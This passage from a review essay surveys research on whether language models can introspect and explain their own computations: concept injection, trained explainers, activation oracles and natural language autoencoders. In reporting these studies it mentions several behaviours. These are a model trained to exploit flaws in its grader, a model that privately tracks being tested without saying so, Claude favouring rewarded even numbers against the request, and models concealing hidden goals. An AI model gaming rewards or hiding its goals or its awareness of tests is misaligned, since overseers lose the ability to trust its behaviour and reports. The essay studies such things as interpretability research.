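### A manipulated prompt or a manipulated activation

Concept injection avoids this problem because nothing in the input reveals the concept. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always both true or both false. A model that can detect only that its state is unusual will therefore pass a test that seems to be about detecting injection.

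In the "gaslight" condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up constantly, but the experimenters don't alter its activations directly. This makes the model's state unusual without an injection. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 11 per cent of trials with a real injection and 49 per cent of gaslight trials.

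That version is a little unfair, because a model has no way to say that someone manipulated the prompt. So Singh and colleagues added this as a third option. Here is how often Llama-3.1-70B gave each answer with one wording of the question, in per cent:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Injected a concept | 22 | 40 | 38 |
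| Manipulated the prompt | 55 | 17 | 28 |

The model answered "injection" more than twice as often after real injections as after manipulated prompts. But after a real injection, it was almost as likely to say the prompt had been manipulated as to answer "injection", and it missed most of the manipulated prompts even though their text was in its context. With another wording, it answered "injection" far too often. No model that passed the two-option test could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

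Llama detected injections best at the second of its 80 layers, where adding a vector may not differ much from changing the input. That could explain some of the confusion. However, Singh and colleagues also tried much later layers and reported the most accurate setting they found. Opus 4.1 might do better, but they could not test the Claude models because outsiders cannot access their activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Singh and colleagues, though. The model Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested did about equally well when the prompt wrongly described the injection as a change to its weights.

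### A program that prints a warning

The second condition is stricter and requires evidence of a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents another internal state. Without that evidence, Singh and colleagues would not count even a perfect score on the three-option test as proof of introspection in the strong sense. A first-order representation is about something other than an internal state, such as bread or the weather.

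Suppose a programmer adds a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a particular activation vector in a model passes a threshold. If injections always push that vector past the threshold and nothing else does, the warning will always be right. It will also be grounded in the internal state and won't depend on anything the model has written. Yet the rule only connects a number to a sentence. It can work without representing the activations as the model's own states, just as a metal strip that bends in the heat can switch off a boiler without representing temperature.

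A first-order account of detection says that models have learned something like this rule. On a second-order account, they represent the fact that their processing is abnormal and report it. Both accounts can predict the same answers, so accuracy won't decide between them. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for several other kinds of evidence:

- The detector should respond to many sorts of abnormal processing, if that is what it represents.
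- Other parts of the model should use its output as information about the model's own processing, for instance by making an answer more cautious.
- It should follow the abnormality and not a cue that usually goes with it. A detector of altered activations should ignore a long vector that arose naturally, and catch an alteration that leaves the length unchanged.

The circuit in Gemma is more elaborate than a single threshold, because it responds to changes in many directions. But it doesn't clearly meet the second-order demand. Many of the gate features also respond to negative answers in ordinary text, so they may have more to do with saying no than with monitoring the model's state.

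### Whether the demand is necessary

One reply is to define introspection by what it does. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition and also require that outsiders lack the same access. They explicitly don't claim to have found second-order monitoring.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, takes a similar approach to a neighbouring ability. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are. The equivalent in some language models concerns small networks called experts. Each layer contains many experts but passes each token to only a few. Geiping asks whether a model can identify which expert handled a given word. The report must be checkable by someone who can see the whole computation, must concern a state that the text doesn't show directly, and must change when that state changes naturally. Information about the state may reach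 the model's answer by any pathway. Geiping leaves the pathway open partly because distinguishing a second-order circuit from a parallel one would be as hard as settling the original question about introspection.

Singh and colleagues largely accept that their opponents use functional definitions, but they object that meeting such a definition doesn't justify the stronger meaning readers may give to "introspective awareness". This objection seems reasonable, and it applies fairly strongly to Lindsey, whose fourth criterion requires a metacognitive representation that he doesn't claim to have shown directly.

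For many purposes, the functional definition is enough. A manager would benefit from a chatbot that reliably reported when the order of the files had affected its ranking, even if a simple detector produced the report. She would need to know how well the detector worked in new situations, because a rule based on one threshold might handle them badly. The tests that Singh and colleagues propose would also help answer that question, whether or not the result is called introspection.

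### Which states reach the answer

A state can be present in a model and affect its processing even when the model doesn't report it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied Qwen's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to see what it would have answered had it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in larger models. Even in trials where the models answered no, the odds of "yes" in their middle layers were often ten to a thousand times higher than without an injection.

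Lindsey produced an unspoken state without injecting anything, by asking models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As Opus 4.1 wrote the sentence, its activations resembled the vector for aquariums more when he had told it to think about aquariums than when he had told it not to. The resemblance disappeared by the last layer, so it had little effect on what the model wrote.

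The reportable states may all belong to a "global workspace," as Gurnee and colleagues propose in the title of their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes information available for report by broadcasting it to many specialized processes at once. If language models have such a workspace, a state outside it could still influence an answer, but asking the model about that state would be unlikely to reveal it. The two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59 might be an example, since the model described carrying the one instead.

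## Models trained to put activations into words

A state that a model doesn't report is still present in its activations, so some researchers train models to describe activations in ordinary language. The descriptions are fluent, as language models' explanations usually are, so readers need a reason other than fluency to believe them.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Intervening on a model's features has given the best reason so far to trust an explanation of how it reached an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that a Texas feature became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. But the feature might have been active only because Dallas is in Texas, while the model went straight from Dallas to Austin. So the researchers suppressed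 the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats this as the standard for judging other methods, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. If Texas had played no causal role, the answer should have stayed "Austin".

Even this standard has a weakness, because the Texas and California features belong to a substitute model that the researchers built to map Haiku, which could match Haiku's outputs while working differently inside. However, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento", and a substitute that misrepresented Haiku's computation would tend to predict effects that didn't appear. The bigger practical problem is that researchers must repeat this laborious tracing for every prompt.

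### Labelling features automatically

A feature is a direction in a model's activations. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary. The network is trained to rebuild activations accurately, whether or not the vectors mean anything to a person, so the features have to be named afterwards. A large model can have millions of features, too many for people to name by hand.

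In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming for individual neurons, the single units of a network, in the early language model GPT-2. Their method is a form of abduction:

1. Collect passages in which the neuron is most active. These are the observations.
2. Have a language model read them and propose a description, such as "city names".
3. Give only the description to a model that predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of some text.
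4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the neuron's real activity.

A description can pass this test without being right. Suppose a neuron responds to any capitalized word that follows "in", and the passages come from travel articles. "City names" will predict its activity well, because travel writers often use phrases like "in Paris" or "in Tokyo". The label will fail on text containing "in March" or "in Parliament". Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it. The proposed descriptions may also be a "bad lot", with no correct description among them.

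The score also concerns only what activates the neuron. A neuron that responds to city names would get the same label whether it helped the model predict the name of a country or a comma.

### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to produce explanations directly. They fine-tuned an "explainer" to answer three types of question about a target model, and used existing techniques to find the correct answers:

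- Features: what kind of input activates this direction? The researchers insert the vector into the explainer's input, where the vector for a word would normally go. The correct answer is a label that an automatic method has already produced.
- Activations: the target reads "Paris is the capital of". If a researcher overwrites some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", does its answer change, and to what?
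- Prompts: a multiple-choice question ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A". Would the target answer differently without the hint, and what would it say?

The experiments tested whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. The model being explained in the first type of question was Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of results below is a judge's rating, out of 100, of how well the explanations matched the known labels. The second is a correlation, multiplied by 100, that measures how well explanations of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted real activity.

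| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (tuned to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (much larger) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (another family) | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did, especially on whole activations, but its two close relatives did about as well. Li and colleagues found that explainers tended to do better the more closely their activations resembled the target's.

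This is weak evidence of privileged access, because the larger Llama and Qwen also had to learn to translate the target's vectors into a form they could use. When the researchers trained that translation in advance for the larger Llama, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to the 33.8 in the table. So at least part of the disadvantage of a model explaining another model's activations came from translating the vectors.

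The questions about hints are a fairer contest, since they contain only text. Here the target was Qwen3 8B, and these are the percentages of completely correct answers:

| Explainer | Overwritten activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Qwen's large advantage on hints may come from self-simulation, which Llama can't use to predict Qwen. Binder and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their own results. The untrained Qwen did so badly partly because it rarely predicted that removing the hint would change anything.

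A model also needed less training data to explain itself than another model needed to explain it. With 0.8 per cent of the examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores on features and activations, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 per cent of its final scores, which were lower. Needing less data matters because the labels are expensive to produce.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

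Those experiments trained the explainer but kept the target fixed, so even the "self-explaining" model was describing an earlier version of itself. Training a model to explain its answers can also change those answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the explanations then fit the earlier version or the trained one.

Suppose Qwen3 8B originally answers A to a question with the hint "A", and B without it. The correct explanation is that removing the hint would change its answer to B. The researchers trained the model on many such explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for departing from its original answers, but some answers still changed. If the model answers B with or without the hint after training, the explanation in its training data is out of date.

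When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's own explanation fitted its new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases. In two other tasks, the figure was 82 per cent for moral judgments that might depend on whether the user was the person in the story, and 63 per cent for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Nothing in the training data had described the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this tendency to explain the new behaviour "introspective coupling".

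The changed model's accuracy does not seem to be due only to the new behaviour being easier to explain. A fresh copy of the original model, trained to explain the same behaviour, was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the changed model itself.

They also looked for a shared mechanism by copying activations between pairs of questions that had the same hint but led the model to behave differently. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because a request for an explanation contains the original question, but the correlation was only 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its new behaviour.

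Coupling seems to need training explanations that mostly fit the model's behaviour as it changes. When the researchers deliberately made some explanations wrong, coupling appeared if at least 70 per cent were right, but not at 60 per cent. Yet it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53 per cent of the time, though Qwen's accuracy about itself fell to 69 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile, and the researchers accept that their account is incomplete.

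The effect also extended to behaviour the model learned separately. The researchers taught it to answer nonsense questions without teaching it to explain those answers, and its explanations were right 90.5 per cent of the time. The same method might let a chatbot report that its ranking of job applicants would change if the files were in another order, even after an update had altered its behaviour. But each model in the study learned to explain only one kind of influence, and the question named that influence, so a manager who didn't suspect the order of the files wouldn't know to ask about it.

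### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer a wider range of questions about activations. An activation oracle is a language model that takes as input a question in ordinary language and the activations of another model, the target. In one example, the target plays a word game in which it must help the user guess "tree" without saying it. When asked about the target's activations, the oracle's answers include both the goal and the secret word.

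They found that oracles could handle situations quite unlike their training, and that more varied training data improved them further. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. The hints are meant to let a player guess "tree", so an oracle that recovered them might guess it too. An investigator who already has the transcript would gain little from such an oracle.

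The question can also introduce an idea into the oracle's answer. If a researcher asks whether the target thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may give whatever answer seems likely. Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10 per cent. They used a simple training method, so better oracles may be less sensitive to wording.

### Natural language autoencoders

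The same researchers had a way to avoid both the leading questions and the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together:

1. They record an activation **h** from one layer of the target, usually about two-thirds of the way up.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, receives **h** in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
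3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target without the layers above that one, reads only the description and outputs a vector **ĥ**.
4. The error is the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ**. The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, receiving a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

They report success as the share of variance recovered:

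share = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This objective does not require descriptions that people can read, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could learn a private code. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage of text. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these summaries. The warm start alone recovers about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the finished autoencoders recover 0.6 to 0.8.

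The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French to check whether they contained a private code. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on reconstruction alone. In each of their case studies they compared the descriptions with some other evidence.

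One experiment used a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, changed related words too, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the second line ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

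In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language, and they found some.

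They also gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the calculator. A map of the model's features, like the one in the Dallas case, supported this.

The most useful and most contentious application is finding out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The researchers examined descriptions of the model's activations at 50 randomly chosen points in each response, and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 sets of test problems, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. They flagged only 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, all of them conversations about designing evaluations. The share of flagged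 responses also tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations toward or away from awareness of being tested.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but the checks don't establish that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented an artificial-sounding prompt or the format of an exam would give the same results.

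The descriptions also contain many false details. One incorrectly described a text on Korean history as citing a particular royal chronicle. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable than those that appeared once. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way.

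### Finding a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it. Consider three descriptions, based on their example:

- This state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately".
- This state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.
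- This state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is estimating the reader's social class.

If the first clause is enough to locate the activation, all three descriptions will score the same, even though they disagree about what the state does. An intervention could distinguish them. If strengthening the state makes the model deliver bad news more gently, that favours the second description.

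In practice, the extra clause will often affect the reconstruction. But the verbalizer is then scored on where the words move the vector, whether or not they are true. A false claim that leads to a nearby vector will score about as well as a true one, which is the same problem Bills and colleagues had with correlated labels.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence against the objection. In their tests, deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the trend was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which is surprising if the reward favours truth. The claims they tested were also all about the text the model was reading, while the objection is about claims describing what the model was doing with that text.

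A more direct test, described in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, used a small Qwen model and warm-started an autoencoder on summaries that Claude had deliberately made implausible. After full training, it recovered 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder with an ordinary warm start. Yet a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent for the other. The judge rated plausibility rather than truth because a claim that doesn't fit the text might still be true of the computation. Both rates are very low, and descriptions from the larger Claude models seem considerably better, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while making almost no plausible claims.

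The best reply is that researchers can use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and then test those in other ways, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, so nobody has to treat reconstruction as proof. This is close to Peirce's view of abduction, and it worked for the Russian replies, where it would have been hard to think of the right question. The approach also helped AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with an autoencoder could discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, though agents that could search the training documents did well without an autoencoder.

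Šekrst and Geld are too pessimistic when they answer that outside tests are least available when people most want the tool, such as when they suspect a model of hiding its goals. They acknowledge that the reconstructor makes some interventions easy. A researcher can edit a claim about what a state does, use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector, add it to the model's activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

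Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a prompt that asked for an odd number but included a rule rewarding even ones. Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of Claude's activations and added the resulting vector, it gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the described state affected the choice, but weaker evidence that the state was a belief about rewards, since the vector may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

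### What each training objective certifies

A good score is evidence only for what the objective measures. For these methods, that is:

| Method | What earns a good score | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | Predicting when a feature is active | The label fits the feature's activity on similar text |
| Explainers trained on labels | Matching those labels | The explainer reproduces the labels, possibly with their mistakes |
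| Explainers trained on interventions | Predicting how a change to an activation or prompt affects the answer | The explainer can usually predict changes of that kind |
| Introspective coupling | Matching explanations of the original behaviour | The model can describe its earlier behaviour; only a separate test shows that it describes its current behaviour |
| Activation oracles | Giving answers already known from the source text | The activations contain enough information to answer such questions |
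| Natural language autoencoders | Rebuilding the activation | The description helps identify the activation |

Only the explainers in the third and fourth rows learn from the results of interventions, so their training comes closest to the standard of the Dallas case. But a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is correct, since a model that is right about hints 83 per cent of the time is still wrong roughly one time in six.

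## Whether explanations inferred about oneself can be reliable

Researchers can train a model to explain itself by using the results of experiments on its behaviour. A model without such training has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, mostly from text. A sceptic can argue that its explanations are then unreliable:

1. A system's account of why it acted is a hypothesis about the cause, not a readout of it.
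2. Inference to the best explanation is reliable only if the true hypothesis is usually among the candidates, the evidence can tell the candidates apart, and the reasoner's idea of a good explanation favours true ones.
3. A language model takes its candidates from what people have written about people's reasons. Its evidence is mostly its own text, and its training rewards explanations that sound right.
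4. So a language model's explanations of itself are unreliable.

Suppose the order of the files determined how a chatbot ranked job applicants. Recruiters rarely give file order as a reason, so the chatbot may never consider it. The chatbot can reread its ranking, but a preference for experience would explain that ranking equally well, and users who rate its explanations will probably prefer that one.

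### Hypotheses and readouts

Not every self-explanation is a hypothesis. In the experiments with fictitious characters, models that reported their preferences faithfully used much the same parts of the network to choose and to report. Atkinson and colleagues could measure this overlap without reading the reports. A model that reports a preference using the same stored information that produces its choices is not guessing. But these preferences were simple, and Atkinson and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to more complicated reports.

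A report can also be partly a readout and partly a guess. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain–computer interface to investigate choice blindness. People's reports of their choices depended on both internal evidence of the decision and the feedback they received. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and people could be very confident in a wrong report.

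Even a direct report of a state becomes a hypothesis once it includes a claim about what the state caused. For example, a woman may remember thinking about traffic, but she is offering a hypothesis when she says that this is why she turned down a home. So the sceptic is mostly right that causal explanations of oneself are hypotheses. But a hypothesis can be well supported, as the one about the midnight snack was, so the sceptic's argument depends on its other premises.

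### Who needs to know that the conditions hold

The conditions for reliable inference are hard to dispute, since nobody can pick the true explanation from a poor set of candidates except by luck. But van Fraassen objected that a reasoner has no grounds for thinking the truth is among her candidates. A chatbot's user can judge whether to trust its explanations even if the chatbot has no such grounds, by counting how often they were right in cases where she knew the cause. Similarly, a patient can trust a doctor with a good record without knowing how the doctor thinks.

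The conditions may also hold for common causes and fail for rare ones. Suppose experience decides 90 of every 100 rankings, the order of the files decides the other ten, and the chatbot always cites experience. Its explanations are right 90 per cent of the time but wrong in every case an auditor would want to find. An outsider who always cited experience would have the same record. The sceptic's premises therefore give us reason to doubt that the chatbot has special authority about itself, but they don't show that it is usually wrong.

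### What training can change

The premise about candidates, evidence and training describes how developers usually make language models, and they could make them differently.

A model's candidate explanations needn't all come from human accounts of human reasons. The models that learned random preferences, for example, could report weights that no text had stated. A model can also use its stored activations as evidence, along with its own text. Qwen sometimes detected an injected concept after the injection had stopped. But such evidence may not distinguish between the candidate explanations, as when models detected something unusual and guessed "apple".

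Developers can also reward accuracy instead of plausibility. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the results of removing hints, and its predictions became far more accurate. However, the question told the model which influence to consider. Such training gives a model a better standard for judging a candidate explanation, but the user still has to suggest one.

The sceptic can conclude only that, without special training, a model's explanation of its own behaviour deserves about as much trust as one from a well-read outsider. Such explanations can still be useful, since those that Mayne and colleagues tested helped readers predict a model's answers.

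### Many explanations of one network

The sceptical argument assumes that a model's behaviour has one true explanation, which the model either finds or misses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, like gate X₁ in Reiter's adder. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers searched this network for circuits, parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour without the rest.

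Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations, or different accounts of the logical steps its parts carried out. For example, a circuit might check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are, or it might look separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that could be running it. They found 159 perfect matches, none of which used more of the network than needed.

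*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up study, attributes much of this to overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. (The title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.) If a lamp hangs from two cables, either of which could hold it, cutting only one leaves the lamp in place. Someone who tests the cables one at a time may conclude that neither matters, and would have to cut both to learn how the lamp stays up. Researchers who switch off one part of a network at a time can make the same mistake.

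*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that wider networks had more equivalent circuits, and that training networks to use fewer connections was only weakly related to having a unique circuit. Those networks were small, however. Larger networks might still have fewer rival explanations, because they do more complicated things that are harder to reproduce.

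Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He ran circuit-finding software with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about how large it was and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the circuit mostly in the early layers, and the next most common mostly in the late layers.

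Some of this disagreement was only about the circuits' size. When Mahale compared the locations of circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for randomly chosen circuits. The software therefore did better than chance, but two competent analysts could easily have described the model differently. This worries Mahale because European law requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and a description that depends on an analyst's settings is poor documentation. The study covers one small model and one task, and the model may have used both early and late layers.

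### Choosing a level of description

Preferring the simplest explanation does not always narrow the candidates to one. Researchers often look for circuits that are faithful, complete and minimal, criteria that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) connects with the explanatory virtues. But many of the XOR circuits and mappings remained after Méloux and colleagues applied such criteria. Two explanations may even be mirror images of each other, in which case neither is simpler.

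Another response is that many of the explanations aren't rivals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that biologists can describe a neuron as firing or describe the ion channels that open and close when it fires. Both descriptions are true, and the biologist's purpose determines which is more useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction. At the most detailed level, a circuit is an accurate but useless interpretation of itself.

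This doesn't remove every conflict. An account that places a behaviour mainly in the early layers still conflicts with one that places it mainly in the late layers, because both describe the network at the same level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. Asking fewer questions won't rule any of them out, because an explanation that answers the full set correctly also answers any part of it.

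A self-explanation can be true even when different circuits could have produced the same behavior. All 85 circuits for XOR agree on the four possible pairs of inputs, so "the output is 1 because the inputs differ" is correct for all of them. Likewise, "I ranked her first because of her experience" can be true whichever circuit did the ranking. It implies that the ranking would probably change if her experience did, and someone can check that. The circuit matters more when two circuits agree on every case tested so far but would differ on new ones. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. That method gives the right sum, but Claude's account would mislead anyone trying to predict how the model handles much longer numbers.

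### What a report or a denial is worth

A user who can't check the cause can still treat a self-report as testimony. She needs to know how often the model reports a state when it is present, how often it reports the state when it is absent, and how common the state is.

Suppose a state is present in 5 per cent of conversations. The model reports it in 20 per cent of the conversations where it is present and in 1 per cent of those where it is absent. These rates are invented, although 20 per cent is about how often Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept. In 10,000 conversations:

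| | State present | State absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports it | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| Model doesn't report it | 400 | 9,405 | 9,805 |

The probability that the state is present is 100/195, or about 51 per cent, if the model reports it, and 400/9,805, or about 4 per cent, if it does not. A report therefore raises the probability about tenfold, even though the model is unreliable. The absence of a report hardly lowers it, because the model usually gives no report even when the state is present.

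The value of a report depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. The standard Claude models Lindsey tested had none in 100 control trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, a report would raise the probability to only 26 per cent.

If a model denies having an internal state whenever it doesn't report it, a denial is no more informative than the absence of a report. Training can make denials even weaker evidence. Suppose developers discourage a model from talking about its internal states, and its rate of reporting a state falls from 20 to 2 per cent when the state is present and from 1 to 0.1 per cent when it is absent. A report would still raise the probability that the state is present from 5 to 51 per cent, but a denial would lower it only to 4.9 per cent.

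When a model reports more freely, its reports can become less trustworthy. When Macar and colleagues removed the component of Gemma's activations associated with refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. If the state were again present 5 per cent of the time, a denial from the altered model would lower the probability to 2 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the original. But a report from the altered model would raise it to only 32 per cent. An investigator who wants to rule out a state might therefore prefer the altered model.

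Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat a model's explanation as testimony and the lack of one as exoneration. The calculation supports the second worry in particular. With false alarms still at 1 per cent, a denial would lower the probability from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent only if the model reported the state about nine times in ten when it was present. The rates must also be measured on similar states. A model's record on injected words such as "bread" is weak evidence of how often it would admit to a hidden goal, which it might have reason to conceal.

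### Asking a system to check itself

Five independent denials would lower the probability in the original example from 5 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. But a model that failed to notice a state the first time will probably fail again, for the same reason. Asking it to review its own explanation has a similar weakness, because the same network proposes the explanation and judges it. If the chatbot cites experience regardless of what decided the ranking, it will do so again when asked a second time, so its consistency is no evidence that experience was the cause.

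A model's confidence in an explanation of itself doesn't make that explanation reliable. Singh and colleagues cite research by Asher Koriat suggesting that people may judge their own memory by cues such as how familiar something feels. A model might likewise judge an explanation by how familiar it sounds, and would then be most confident in the most conventional one.

Explaining one's reasoning can also change it. Šekrst and Geld report an analysis of 94 studies in which people spoke while doing a task. Thinking aloud alone had no detectable average effect on their accuracy, but having to describe or explain their thinking was associated with a change in performance. A system that explains each step as it works may therefore be describing a process it wouldn't otherwise have used.

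Šekrst and Geld also recall Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. A commission of experts was satisfied that the performance was real. Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed. The horse had been reacting to the questioners' posture. More correct answers under the old conditions would not have revealed the mistake.

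A comparable test is to ask the chatbot whether its ranking would change if the files were in another order, and then reorder them. The result could show that its explanation is wrong. With suitable software, the chatbot could run the test itself by sending the reordered files to a fresh copy. It would then be learning about itself as an outsider would, but from much better evidence than its own opinion. Someone else should still choose the tests, because a model that had not identified file order as a possible cause would not test it.

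Agreement with an independent method is also better evidence than agreement between two self-reports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers can test whether methods agree without first deciding whether one true account exists. This matters because having models interpret themselves is now a recognized research programme, one of six that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

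Interventions on activations are stronger evidence still, but researchers can make tests based on them too easy to pass. One common test copies activations from one input into the processing of another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) allows very complicated ways of matching the algorithm to the network, and reports scores above 80 per cent on this test for untrained networks with random weights. A high score therefore means little unless the same procedure gives a low score on an untrained network.

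### When a self-explanation would deserve trust

A self-explanation that a system has inferred would deserve considerable trust if it met these conditions:

- It is clear what the explanation covers and at what level, so that people can work out what would count against it.
- The system has identified causes of this kind before, including unusual ones that the question didn't name.
- In similar cases, the system's explanation changed when the cause changed and stayed the same when it didn't, and someone has measured how often each happened.
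- The explanation correctly predicts new cases that someone else chose, and does so better than an outsider's explanation.
- Altering the supposed cause inside the model changes its behaviour as the explanation implies, in a test that false explanations tend to fail.

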